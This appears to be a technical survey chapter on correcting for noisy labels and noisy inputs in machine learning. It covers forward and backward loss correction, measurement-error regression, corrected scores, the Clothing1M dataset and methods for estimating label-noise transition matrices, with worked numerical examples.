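The proof extends the one for forward correction. If η is the vector of true class probabilities, the expected loss on the observed labels is ηᵀTB φ(Fᵀp), which equals (Fᵀη)ᵀ φ(Fᵀp). This is the expected value of φ when the true probabilities are Fᵀη and the predicted probabilities are Fᵀp, so the same argument applies with F in place of T.

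The family suits labels corrupted by two kinds of noise. Suppose the apprentices from the earlier example make their usual errors, and a privacy mechanism then flips some of their labels by randomised response at ε = 1. The learner can use backward correction for the flips and forward correction for the apprentices' errors. For a reported "ill", the loss is 1.582 times the cross-entropy for "ill" minus 0.582 times the cross-entropy for "healthy", both computed on 0.1 + 0.6q instead of on the prediction q. Because 0.1 + 0.6q always lies between 0.1 and 0.7, this loss can't fall below −0.14 for a reported "ill" or −1.2 for a reported "healthy", whereas a pure backward loss would have no lower limit.

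Bacaicoa-Barber and Cid-Sueiro compared forward, backward and mixed losses on noisy and complementary labels, using banknote data, MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and an artificial dataset of 4,000 points from four overlapping groups. Most image experiments used 4 runs of 40 passes through the data, and the artificial dataset used 10 runs of 50. Forward correction generally had the highest median accuracy and backward correction the lowest, with the mixed loss in between. On the artificial data, where the true class probabilities are known, forward correction also gave the closest estimates of those probabilities.

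They also give a theoretical reason. If many examples share the same input, the learner is in effect estimating the class probabilities from the frequencies of the observed labels, and no choice of B and F gives an estimate with lower variance than forward correction does.

A case with missing labels illustrates this. Suppose 90% of the patients with a certain chart are ill, and half of all diagnoses are missing at random. The observed labels are "ill", "healthy" and "missing", so T has two rows and three columns and there are many valid reconstruction matrices. The table gives the approximate standard error of the estimated probability of illness from 100 patients, when the learner uses cross-entropy:

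| Method | Charge for "ill" | Charge for "missing" | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, with R = Tᵀ(TTᵀ)⁻¹ | 1.33 ℓ(+) − 0.67 ℓ(−) | 0.67 ℓ(+) + 0.67 ℓ(−) | 0.068 |
| Backward, splitting missing labels evenly | 1.5 ℓ(+) − 0.5 ℓ(−) | 0.5 ℓ(+) + 0.5 ℓ(−) | 0.058 |
| Backward, ignoring missing labels | 2 ℓ(+) | 0 | 0.042 |
| Forward | ℓ(+) + constant | constant | 0.042 |

The top row uses the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, the standard way to "invert" a matrix that isn't square, and it does worst here. The best backward correction performs as well as the forward correction. In general, the best R depends on the probabilities the learner is trying to estimate, whereas the forward loss needs only T.

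When T is square and invertible, as it is for noisy labels and for uniform complementary labels, there is only one R. The forward and backward losses then give the same estimate whenever that estimate is a valid probability, so their variances are equal and the theorem doesn't explain the gaps in those experiments. The gaps must have other causes, such as the backward loss having no lower bound or the two losses weighting inputs differently.

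The proof also assumes that forward correction always uses the best way of inverting T. This is true of cross-entropy in large samples, because minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation, but not of squared error, even though squared error is also strictly proper. In the missing-label example, forward correction with squared error has a standard error of 0.058, which is larger than that of the best backward correction with cross-entropy.

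Candidate sets are the better test of the theorem, because T then has more columns than rows. Bacaicoa-Barber and Cid-Sueiro compared six losses on them, including backward corrections with the pseudo-inverse and with an R that approximates the best one by using overall label frequencies in place of the unknown probabilities for each input. This R beat the pseudo-inverse, and adding a forward component helped further. Plain forward correction had the highest median accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the artificial data.

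## Noise in the inputs instead of the labels

The corrections so far dealt with wrong or incomplete labels, but inputs can also be wrong, as when a thermometer is off by half a degree or people misremember their income. Sometimes the size of the error is known. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) gives the example of medical devices with a known error variance, and people who add noise to data for privacy know how much they added.

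### A line through noisy readings

Suppose that y is exactly 2x, that x has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the learner sees a reading x̃ = x + u instead of x. The error u has mean 0 and variance 0.5 and is independent of x. The model predicts wx̃ and trains on squared loss. For a given x and y, the average loss over the errors is

E(y − wx̃)² = (y − wx)² + 0.5w².

The cross term disappears because the error averages to zero. Noise therefore adds a penalty on the weight, and training on the noisy readings makes the slope too small:

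| Slope w | Clean loss | Loss on noisy readings | Noisy loss minus 0.5w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

Uncorrected least squares gives a slope of 1.33, which is the true slope times 1/(1 + 0.5). Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. Subtracting 0.5w² recovers the clean loss for every slope, so the correction is unbiased and the minimum moves to 2. The learner needs to know the variance of the errors, but not their shape or anything about the distribution of x.

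Whether to correct depends on how people will use the model. If it will only receive readings from the same instrument, the uncorrected slope of 1.33 is better because it has the lowest loss on such readings. The slope of 2 is right for accurate inputs, or for someone who wants to know how y depends on x.

Unlike a corrected loss for noisy labels, which needs only the model's predicted probabilities and the observed label, this correction depends on the model's weight, through the term 0.5w². For a reading of 1 with y = 2, a model that always predicts 2 and a model that predicts 2x̃ both predict 2, so both have a squared loss of 0. The corrected loss is 0 for the constant model and −2 for the sloping one, because an error in the reading would have changed only the sloping model's prediction.

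### More inputs than examples

With several inputs, the penalty becomes βᵀΣβ per example, where β is the vector of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) gives this identity and the correction that subtracts the penalty.

On a finite sample, the correction can subtract too much. With one input and no intercept, the corrected training loss is a parabola in w whose leading coefficient is the average of x̃² minus 0.5. If the readings are close enough to zero, this coefficient is negative and the loss has no minimum. *Unbiased Estimation of a Nonlinear Function of a Normal Mean* (Stefanski, 1989) gives the condition for a line with an intercept, where the readings' squared deviations from their mean must add up to more than n times the error variance. In the example, if x and the errors are normal, about one in twenty samples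 of ten readings violates this condition. The usual formula for the corrected slope still returns a number for those samples, but that slope maximizes the loss.

This always happens when there are more inputs than examples. With 100 inputs and 60 examples, there are at least 40 independent directions in which the weights can change without changing any prediction on the training data. The squared loss is flat in these directions, so after the subtraction the corrected loss falls without limit along them. The backward loss for labels has the same weakness, but here the corrected loss is not convex even for a linear model with squared loss.

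Loh and Wainwright (2011), in *High-Dimensional Regression with Noisy and Missing Data*, prove that the problem is manageable if only k of the p true weights are nonzero. They add the lasso penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and also cap that sum. The cap rules out the directions in which the corrected loss curves downward, since the loss still curves upward along changes that involve only a few weights. The learner takes ordinary gradient steps and moves back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step exceeds the cap.

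They show that, with high probability, every global minimum is close to the true weights and gradient descent ends up close to every global minimum. The error shrinks like √(k log p / n), the same rate as with clean inputs, but with a larger constant. If x has variance 1 and y scatters around the line with variance 1, input errors of variance 0.5 slightly more than double the bound, so the same guarantee requires about 4.4 times as many examples. In their simulations, gradient descent reached the same solution from ten random starting points. The simulations that tested the rate used input errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is mild for inputs with variance 1.

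Setting the cap requires the learner to guess an upper limit on the size of the true weights. *CoCoLasso for High-Dimensional Error-in-Variables Regression* (Datta and Zou, 2015) avoids the non-convexity by replacing the corrected covariance matrix with the nearest matrix that has no negative eigenvalues.

Loh and Wainwright also treat missing inputs as a kind of noise. If each value is missing with a known probability ρ, the learner fills the gaps with zeros, divides all values by 1 − ρ and removes a fraction ρ of each squared term. If the error variance is unknown, the learner can estimate it as half the average squared difference between two readings per patient. Loh and Wainwright prove that their guarantee still holds when the learner estimates the variance from separate samples of the noise.

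### Corrected scores

The same approach works for other models. Wherever the loss contains a function of the true input, the learner replaces it with a function of the reading that has the right average. Statisticians usually apply this to the score, which is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters, and call the result a corrected score. Stefanski worked out when such replacements exist for normal errors with known variance σ², and Nakamura's *Corrected score function for errors-in-variables models* (1990) applied the method to generalised linear models, a family that includes linear, Poisson and logistic regression. Some replacements are:

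| Function of the true input | Replacement |
|---|---|
| x | x̃ |
| x² | x̃² − σ² |
| x³ | x̃³ − 3σ²x̃ |
| e^(wx) | e^(wx̃ − w²σ²/2) |
| sin x | e^(σ²/2) · sin x̃ |
| 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | none |

The powers cover polynomial regression, and the exponential covers Poisson regression, which models counts. The function in the bottom row turns a score into a probability in logistic regression. It has no replacement, however small the errors are.

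To prove this, suppose a function g(x̃) averages to 1/(1 + e^(−x)) for every true x. The average is an integral of g against the normal density centred on x. Replacing x with a complex number c + di multiplies the size of the density by only e^(d²/2σ²), so the integral stays finite. The average therefore extends to a function that is finite and smooth on the whole complex plane. Any two such extensions of the same function agree, so this one must match 1/(1 + e^(−x)). But 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is infinite at x = πi, because e^(−πi) is −1, so g can't exist.

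Stefanski shows that the function must be "entire", meaning smooth on the whole complex plane. This condition also rules out exact corrections for ReLU networks under normal noise, because averaging over normal errors produces a function without corners, while the output of a ReLU network has them.

For small errors, an approximate correction subtracts σ²/2 times the second derivative of the score with respect to the input. The same method can be applied to the logistic function alone, which equals 0.731 at a true input of 1. With errors of variance 0.5, the function averages 0.712 uncorrected and 0.728 corrected. Stefanski shows that this correction needs only the mean and variance of the errors, so it may be the safer choice when nobody knows whether they are normal.

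An exact correction can produce a log-likelihood with no maximum. Stefanski shows this for waiting times whose mean depends exponentially on x, where the corrected log-likelihood keeps rising as the slope goes to infinity. In large samples, the corrected score equations still have a solution near the true parameter values. In Stefanski's experience, Newton's method nearly always finds it when started from the uncorrected estimate.

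*Conditional scores and optimal scores for generalized linear measurement-error models* (Stefanski and Carroll, 1987) fits logistic regression with noisy inputs by conditioning on a combination of the reading and the label. Let c be the intercept, w the slope, σ² the noise variance and y the label, 0 or 1. The method combines the reading x̃ and the label into d = x̃ + wσ²y. Given d, the label no longer depends on the unknown true input, and the probability that y = 1 is the logistic function of c + wd − w²σ²/2. Estimating equations built on this probability recover the true c and w in large samples. *A note on corrected-score estimation* (Buzas and Stefanski, 1996) extends corrected scores to logistic regression for rare events, where the probability is close to an exponential.

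Noise in an input with only a few possible values is much easier to correct. Suppose a record of whether a patient smokes has the apprentices' error rates, so that 30% of smokers appear as non-smokers and 10% of non-smokers appear as smokers. The learner can invert the table of these rates just as it would for labels. For a recorded smoker, the corrected loss is 1.5 times the loss of the model's prediction for a smoker minus 0.5 times the loss of its prediction for a non-smoker with the same label. This correction is exact for any model and any finite loss. It requires running the model on each patient twice, once as a smoker and once as a non-smoker, whereas label correction needs only one prediction.

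### Neural networks with noisy inputs

Input noise shrinks estimated effects in neural networks in the same way as in linear regression. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports simulations that estimate the effect of an image on an outcome while controlling for another variable. Adding more noise to the control variable left more bias, and increasing the sample size did not reduce it. When the control variable was pure noise, the bias was as large as with no control.

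*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) proposes LatentNN, which estimates each true input along with the network's weights instead of correcting the loss. For each example, training balances the error between the estimated and observed inputs against the error between the prediction and y, with each error scaled by its known variance.

In the example with y = 2x, this gives the right slope of 2 if the learner treats y as exact. But the method requires knowing the total scatter in y around the line. If y varied around the line with variance 1 and the learner still treated it as exact, the slope would be 2.5. Subtracting 0.5w² would still give 2, because scatter in y doesn't affect that correction. LatentNN also adds at least one unknown per example, so more data does not make the true inputs easier to estimate.

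### What label noise and input noise change

Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson's theory covers both kinds of noise. It splits a corruption into a part that changes the input and a part that changes the label, and classifies each part by what it depends on:

| What changes | What the change depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | True input | A noisy thermometer |
| Input | True label | Style transfer, which redraws images in the style of a class |
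| Input | Both | An attacker who alters a photograph to change its predicted class |
| Label | True label | The apprentices' diagnoses |
| Label | Input | Annotators whose answers depend only on what the photograph looks like |
| Label | Both | Rearrest records, with error rates that differ by race |

Iacovissi and colleagues show that a change to the input and a change to the label can combine in seven ways. They put corruptions that don't split into these two parts in a separate class.

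Their central tool is the fact that a model's risk on corrupted data equals its risk on clean data under a blurred loss, which averages the original loss over all the ways the noise could change each clean point. The equation for (y − wx̃)² above is an example.

If only the labels are noisy, the blurring affects the loss but not the model's input or prediction. The blurred loss for true class i is the sum of T_ij · ℓ_j over the observed labels j.

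Noise in the inputs blurs the model as well as the loss. Suppose a rule calls patients feverish when the thermometer reads above 38.0°, and the thermometer's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5°. The rule will call a patient whose true temperature is 38.2° feverish only 66% of the time. The probability of being called feverish rises gradually with the true temperature instead of jumping at 38.0°. A learner who chooses among thresholds on noisy readings is in effect choosing among these gradual curves. Iacovissi and colleagues conclude that label noise changes only the loss, while input noise changes both the loss and the model class, and that these two changes usually can't be separated.

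### A loss that depends on the whole model

They use a small ReLU network to show that the usual kind of corrected loss, which depends only on the prediction and the observed label, can fail when inputs are noisy. A one-input version illustrates the argument. Suppose the network gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−max(0, x))), which is 0.5 for every x below zero and increases with x above zero. Suppose also that the instrument always reads 2 too low.

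Readings of −3 and −1 then come from true values of −1 and 1. The network predicts 0.5 for both readings, but on the true values it would predict 0.5 and 0.73. For a positive label, the clean losses are 0.69 and 0.31. A corrected loss that depends only on the prediction and the label is the same for both readings, so it can't equal both clean losses.

Adding 2 to every reading before training solves the problem in this example, so the example rules out only losses of the usual form. Iacovissi and colleagues replace these with a generalised loss, which takes the whole model as an argument along with the observed input and label. It is the average of the model's losses on all the true examples that could have produced the observed one, weighted by how probable each is. In the shifted case, this is the model's loss when its input is the reading plus 2. They prove that if some model in the class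 attains the lowest clean risk, it also attains the lowest risk under the generalised loss on corrupted data.

They describe their formulas as suggesting "a negative result" for standard loss correction under input noise, which is fair for losses of the usual form. But there are other ways to correct for input noise besides their generalised loss. The corrected squared loss for noisy readings is exact and needs no information about how probable the true inputs are. It can be negative (it was −2 for the sloping model), whereas their loss cannot, because it is an average of ordinary losses. Stefanski's theorem is a stricter limit, because it rules out every correction that works for each true input separately, even one that uses the whole model.

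### Weighting examples instead of moving them

Iacovissi and colleagues contrast inverting a kernel with importance weighting, another way to correct a loss. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by the example's probability under the clean distribution divided by its probability under the corrupted one. It suits data in which some cases appear too often or too rarely but each recorded case is accurate.

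Suppose half of a clinic's patients are ill and the clinic loses half of the records of healthy patients. Ill patients then make up two thirds of the remaining records, and weights of 0.75 for ill patients and 1.5 for healthy ones restore the balance. A noise kernel is not a natural description of this loss. The loss multiplies the proportion of ill patients by 1.33 and that of healthy ones by 0.67, whereas a kernel sends each patient somewhere with a total probability of 1. A kernel could produce the same proportions, for example by making a third of the healthy patients ill, but the clinic lost records and didn't alter any.

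Reweighting works only if every clean case can also occur in the corrupted data. In the example with y = 2x, all clean points lie on a line, but noisy readings almost never do, so no set of weights can recover the clean data from them. Subtracting 0.5w² from the loss still recovers the slope.

Suitable weights exist for label noise, but they depend on the clean probability that the model is supposed to learn. If an input has a 0.9 clean probability of being positive and labels flip at a rate of 0.2, the probability of observing a positive label is 0.74. The weights are 0.9/0.74 = 1.22 for an observed positive and 0.1/0.26 = 0.38 for an observed negative, so computing them this way requires knowing the 0.9.

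### Reversing the noise with Bayes' rule

The probabilities in the generalised loss come from what Iacovissi and colleagues call the Bayesian inverse of the noise kernel. For a given observation, it is the probability of each clean data point that could have produced it. When there are finitely many possibilities, it is simply Bayes' rule:

P(true | observed) = P(true) · P(observed | true) / P(observed).

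This inverse always exists in their setting, even when no reconstruction matrix does. Its entries are probabilities, so it never produces negative losses. But computing it requires P(true), the clean distribution, which the learner doesn't have. If the flip rates add up to 1, for example, the Bayesian inverse returns the clean probabilities used to compute it.

Iacovissi and colleagues illustrate the inverse with labels that flip at the same rate in both directions, and compute it from the overall frequencies of the two classes. The corrected loss is then the same function of the prediction and the observed label for every input. A test with two inputs shows that this loss is generally biased, although they state that it is unbiased.

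Suppose two inputs are equally likely, with clean probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the positive class, and each label flips with probability 0.2. Each class makes up half of the data, so by Bayes' rule an observed label is correct with probability 0.8. The corrected loss is 0.8ℓ(+) + 0.2ℓ(−) for an observed positive and 0.2ℓ(+) + 0.8ℓ(−) for an observed negative. The first input is observed as positive with probability 0.74, so the total weight on ℓ(+) is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

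| Correction | Learned probability, first input | Learned probability, second input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian inverse from class frequencies | 0.644 | 0.356 |
| Reconstruction matrix | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The inverse from class frequencies moves both predictions further from the truth. In effect it adds a second round of noise, and it is exact only for models that ignore the input. It does more damage when classes are rare. In the clinic where 5% of patients are ill, only 27% of the patients whom the apprentices label "ill" are ill, and 1.7% of those they label "healthy" are ill too. A patient who is certainly ill would get a predicted probability of illness of 0.7 × 0.27 + 0.3 × 0.017, or about 0.19.

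An exact inverse has to differ for each input. For the first input, a positive label is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8/0.74 = 0.973, and a negative label is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.2/0.26 = 0.692. The average is 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.692 = 0.9, which is the correct clean probability, but we had to know that probability to do the calculation.

Noisy inputs lead to the same difficulty. In the regression example, suppose the learner knows that x and the errors are normally distributed. Bayes' rule applied to the readings alone gives a distribution of possible true inputs for each reading. Minimizing the squared loss averaged over this distribution gives a slope of 1.33, the same as with no correction. The distribution has to take y into account as well, which requires the relationship between x and y that the learner is trying to estimate.

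The learner can replace the unknown clean probability with the model's current estimate, updating that estimate during training. For noisy labels, this gives the soft targets of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, and a gradient step on them is a step on the forward loss. The learner needs to know only T for this, but for noisy inputs it would also need the distribution of the true inputs.

Iacovissi and colleagues note in a footnote that the inverse requires the clean distribution as well as the kernel, and they present their formulas to show how complicated correction becomes, not as a practical tool. Their theory assumes a known kernel, a bounded loss (which excludes ordinary cross-entropy) and, for noisy inputs, a best model within the class. It also compares whole distributions, so it leaves out the effects of finite samples and imperfect optimisation.

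## Clothing photographs with unknown noise rates

Every correction so far uses known noise rates. For labels taken from the web, the rates are unknown, and the chance of an error can differ from one photograph to the next. The usual test case is Clothing1M, a dataset that Xiao, Xia and colleagues built for *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification* (2015).

Xiao et al. (2015) collected photographs from online shopping sites and defined 14 classes, such as T-shirt, hoodie and down coat. They labeled a photograph if the seller's text contained keywords for only one class, and discarded the rest. This gave them one million photographs with unchecked labels. People checked the labels of another 72,409 photographs by hand (47,570 for training, 14,313 for validation and 10,526 for testing). The keyword labels were right 61.54% of the time.

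The errors are very uneven. Sellers label 92% of shawls correctly but only 11% of sweaters. This is the part of the transition matrix T that covers sweaters and knitwear:

| | Observed "Knitwear" | Observed "Sweater" | Any other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly knitwear | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Truly a sweater | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

Sweaters are more likely than knitwear to be labeled "Knitwear", and knitwear is more likely than sweaters to be labeled "Sweater". Several estimation methods assume that the items most likely to carry a class's label are always those that belong to the class. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) counts 149 correct and 1,185 wrong labels in the worst class, which must be the sweaters, and reports that most methods for detecting wrong labels did no better than chance on that class.

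### Noise that depends on the photograph

Under a single matrix, every sweater has the same chance of each label. But Xiao and colleagues found that mislabelled photographs often resemble each other. Hoodies labelled "Windbreaker", for example, share a look that correctly labelled hoodies lack.

They therefore let the noise vary by photograph. In their model a label is either correct, randomly wrong (any other class is equally likely) or wrong in a way that makes sense, such as "Chiffon" for a thin T-shirt. A neural network predicts the probability of each type from the photograph. It gave a 91% chance of a correct label for one clear photograph of a T-shirt and 24% for an ambiguous one.

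This is input-dependent noise, also called instance-dependent noise, in which each photograph x has its own transition matrix T(x). *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that this makes the problem much harder. With 14 classes, class-dependent noise has 196 constants to estimate, while input-dependent noise has 196 functions of the whole photograph.

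Loss correction still works if the learner somehow knows T(x). *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* proves that Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss for two classes is still unbiased when the formula uses each input's own flip rates, a(x) and b(x), as long as they sum to less than 1 for every input. With more classes, the learner multiplies the losses by the inverse of T(x).

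The variance added by the correction also differs between photographs. At a flip rate of 5% in both directions, the loss for the observed label gets a weight of 1.06 and the loss for the other label gets −0.06. At 40%, the weights are 3 and −2, so the most ambiguous photographs contribute most of the variance.

The same paper describes a case in which no correction is necessary. Suppose the flip rate f(x) depends on the input but not on the true class, and stays below one half. The more likely class at each input is then the same in clean and noisy data. For the zero-one loss, a model's excess clean risk is at most 1/(1 − 2f_max) times its excess noisy risk, where f_max is the highest flip rate at any input. If f_max is 40%, the factor is 5. These results hold only when the decision threshold is a probability of one half. A doctor who treats patients whose true probability of disease is above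 0.8 should use a threshold of 0.74 on the noisy probability where the flip rate is 0.1, but 0.62 where it is 0.3, and so needs to know f(x). Clothing1M doesn't fit this case because most sweaters are labeled "Knitwear".

### What noisy labels cannot reveal

Suppose that 74% of photographs like a particular one carry the label "Sweater" and the rest carry "Knitwear". All of these explanations fit:

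| Explanation | True probability of a sweater | Sweaters labelled "Knitwear" | Knitwear labelled "Sweater" | Observed "Sweater" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Equal flips | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.74 |
| Sellers overuse "Sweater" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.567 | 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.567 = 0.74 |

In each row the two error rates add up to less than 1, so the usual condition for correction holds, but the bottom row makes a different class more likely. If T(x) can be anything, the learner can choose an explanation separately for every photograph, and every set of choices fits the noisy dataset equally well. The clean posterior and T(x) are therefore not identifiable, even with more data.

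Xiao and colleagues warn that learning every part of their noise model at once could produce a trivial solution, in which the network gives all photographs the same class and treats the variety of labels as noise. To prevent this, they estimated how often classes were confused with each other from checked labels, then kept those estimates fixed.

Other researchers restrict how T(x) can vary. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that similar photographs have similar matrices. This helps to stabilise an estimate but can't make T(x) identifiable alone, since the "no noise" explanation gives every photograph the same matrix and so satisfies the assumption perfectly. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists other assumptions, such as an upper limit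 on the noise rates or noise that comes from particular parts of an image. Its own method uses the fact that the class helps to cause the photograph, so the way photographs cluster gives information about their true classes.

*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) splits each photograph into a part that determines the class and a part that causes labelling errors, and proves that a causal version of T(x) is identifiable if the learner can recover the second part. This might work when a cluttered background causes the errors. It looks less promising for sweaters, where the knit that defines the garment probably also confuses the seller.

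*Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) estimates how the most probable class of each photograph, instead of its actual class, turns into the observed label. The most probable class is fixed for each photograph, and the method collects examples of it from the noisy data. Collecting them requires its own assumption about the noise, because the most common label for most sweaters is wrong.

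More information per example also helps, such as the score attached to each label in the 2020 paper on confidence scores. *InstanT* (2023) argues that in semi-supervised learning, where a model labels most of the data itself, T(x) is identifiable with more than three labelled samples per class. The proof relies on Kruskal's theorem, which generally needs at least three independent noisy views of the same example. A shop photograph with one seller's label provides only one such view.

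### Estimating a single matrix

Most methods estimate one matrix T for the whole dataset instead of T(x). The simplest way is to take photographs that have both a seller's label and a label checked by people, and estimate T_ij as the share of photographs of true class i that sellers labeled j. *CleanNet* (2017) found about 25,000 training photographs and 7,000 validation photographs in Clothing1M with both labels. With the 1,334 sweaters mentioned above, the estimate of 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.01. With 20 sweaters, the standard error would be 0.07. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) argues that data with both kinds of label are often unavailable.

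Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2018. Their trusted examples need only a correct label. The learner

1. trains a network on the noisy data, so that it predicts noisy labels,
2. runs it on the trusted examples of class i,
3. uses the average of its predictions as row i of T.

This is accurate if each input has one definite class, but not if the classes overlap. In the earlier example, two equally common inputs have clean probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the flip rate is 0.2, so a perfect network predicts an observed positive with probabilities 0.74 and 0.26. Of the true positives, 90% have the first input and 10% the second, so the average prediction is 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.692. The estimated flip rate is then 0.308 instead of 0.2, because the method counts the overlap between the classes as noise.

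Without any trusted labels, the learner can look for anchor points, which are inputs that almost certainly belong to one class. Patrini and colleagues showed how to use them with many classes. At an anchor point for class i, the only possible source of a label j is a flip from i to j, so the noisy posterior at that input is row i of T. The learner

1. trains a network on the noisy labels,
2. finds, for each class i, the input to which the network gives the highest probability of the label i,
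3. copies the network's predicted probabilities for that input into row i.

For most experiments they replaced the highest probability with the 97th percentile, which is less sensitive to outliers.

The method needs true anchor points and a network that predicts noisy labels accurately. Without anchor points, it overestimates the noise. Suppose labels flip equally in both directions and the probability of a positive noisy label ranges from 0.26 to 0.74 over all inputs. A flip rate of 0.2 with clean probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 would produce this range, and so would a flip rate of 0.26 with clean probabilities between 0 and 1. The method always estimates 0.26, because it assumes that the clean label of the most extreme input is certain. An overconfident network makes the method underestimate the noise. If the network has memorised its noisy labels, it predicts them with near certainty,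 and the estimated flip rate is close to zero.

There is also a hidden assumption about names. The input most likely to get the label i must really belong to class i. The heavy noise in Patrini and colleagues' tests often broke this rule. Here is the test accuracy, in percent, that forward correction reached with the true matrix and with the estimated one:

| Dataset, heavy noise | No correction | True T | Estimated T | Labels more common on another class |
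|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 71.4 | 84.7 | 84.2 | 0 of 2 |
| IMDB, embedding | 58.1 | 80.9 | 73.0 | 0 of 2 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 53.6 | 87.6 | 77.6 | 2 of 10 |
| MNIST | 53.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 | 3 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 | 100 of 100 |

The last column, calculated from the noise design, explains much of the losses. On MNIST, 60% of 2s carry the label 7 but only 40% of 7s keep it. The images most likely to carry a 7 are therefore 2s, so the estimated rows for 2 and 7 are the same. The method also swaps the names of 5 and 6. On CIFAR-100, 60% of each class is labelled as the next class in its group, so the method gives every class the name of the next one. Even a perfect network with unlimited images would have got nearly every name wrong, although Patrini and colleagues suspected that the problem was the small number of images per class.

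The rule holds when the noise is mild. On CIFAR-10 with 20% class-dependent noise, the deeper network reached 90.1% accuracy with the estimated matrix and 89.9% with the true one. The rule fails for sweaters and knitwear in Clothing1M, where the method would use a sweater as its example of knitwear and a piece of knitwear as its example of a sweater, and so swap the two classes.

Some later methods don't search for anchor points. VolMinNet, from 2021, learns the classifier and T together, using the matrix with the smallest determinant among those that fit the noisy labels. With two classes, this gives the same estimate as searching for anchor points. In the example with probabilities between 0.26 and 0.74, a flip rate of 0.2 gives a determinant of 0.6 and 0.26 gives 0.48, so VolMinNet's estimate is also 0.26. With more classes, it can recover T without exact anchor points if the inputs are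 varied enough.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested such estimators on medical images. With symmetric noise, a smaller error in VolMinNet's estimate of T usually went with higher accuracy, but the error grew sharply once more than half of the labels were wrong. Methods that estimate T did much worse on input-dependent noise than on symmetric noise.

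### An estimator with guarantees

The averaging and anchor methods both rely on a network's probabilities, which are hard to get right. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues avoid these probabilities in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (September 2026), which gives what they believe are the first finite-sample guarantees for an estimator of T.

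Selective classification lets a model abstain on difficult cases. For each class j, their first algorithm

1. trains a two-class model, on half of the data, to tell examples with the label j from all others,
2. ranks the other half by the model's score and accepts the top examples, choosing the cutoff at which the largest share carry the label j, subject to a minimum number of accepted examples,
3. uses the frequencies of all labels among the accepted examples as row j of T.

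If the accepted group contains only class j, those frequencies differ from row j only by sampling error. The model has to rank examples well, but its scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. The second algorithm replaces the ranking with a series of classifiers, each trained with a different penalty for rejecting an example.

The method assumes that the noise depends only on the true class, that each label j is more common on class j than on any other class, and that each class has a reasonably large group of inputs that nearly all belong to it. The last assumption is looser than requiring perfect anchor points.

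For an accepted group of m examples and K classes, the error in any entry of row j is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

C_j · (r + e) + √(2 log(K/δ) / m).

Here r is the smallest share of examples from other classes that any group of the minimum size could contain, and e measures how far the accepted group falls short of the best possible one. The factor C_j is 2 divided by the gap between T_jj and the largest other entry in column j. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, C_j is 2.6. If 45% of each class is mislabeled as one other class, C_j is 20, so a group with 1% impurity allows an error of 0.2.

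The guarantee is more useful for showing how the error shrinks than for estimating its size. The learner can't compute the bound because r depends on the true classes and C_j on the unknown T. For the ranking algorithm, the sampling term has much larger constants because the learner chooses the cutoff after looking at the data. On MNIST, this term stays above 1, the largest possible error in a probability, until the group has many thousands of examples.

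The main improvement is in how fast the error shrinks as the data grows. Sampling error halves with four times as much data. The error of an estimated probability at a single point can shrink as slowly as n to the power −α/(2α + d), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of input features and α measures smoothness. At that rate, with d = 10 and α = 1, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data.

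The experiments used artificial noise on four datasets. The table gives the average error per entry of T for the anchor method, the ranking algorithm and the penalty algorithm, in that order. For Letter (26 letters) and Satellite (six classes), the classifiers were random forests, which average many decision trees. The MNIST classifier was a neural network, and the CIFAR-10 classifier was a simple model trained on the features of a large pretrained network.

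| Dataset | 20% symmetric noise | 45% flip to one other class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.009 / 0.008 / 0.006 | 0.029 / 0.036 / 0.015 |
| MNIST | 0.010 / 0.008 / 0.004 | 0.016 / 0.033 / 0.008 |
| Letter | 0.044 / 0.005 / 0.006 | 0.046 / 0.014 / 0.014 |
| Satellite | 0.022 / 0.019 / 0.021 | 0.039 / 0.044 / 0.045 |

The new algorithms improved most on Letter, where the anchor method's average error of 0.044 adds up to 1.1 across a row of 26 entries. The largest possible total is 2, so the anchor method's matrix was badly wrong. The new algorithms brought the total down to about 0.15. The anchor method did best on Satellite with 45% flips, and it also beat the ranking algorithm on CIFAR-10 and MNIST under that kind of noise. In a separate test, the anchor method's error grew with the number of input features, while the new methods' error stayed flat.

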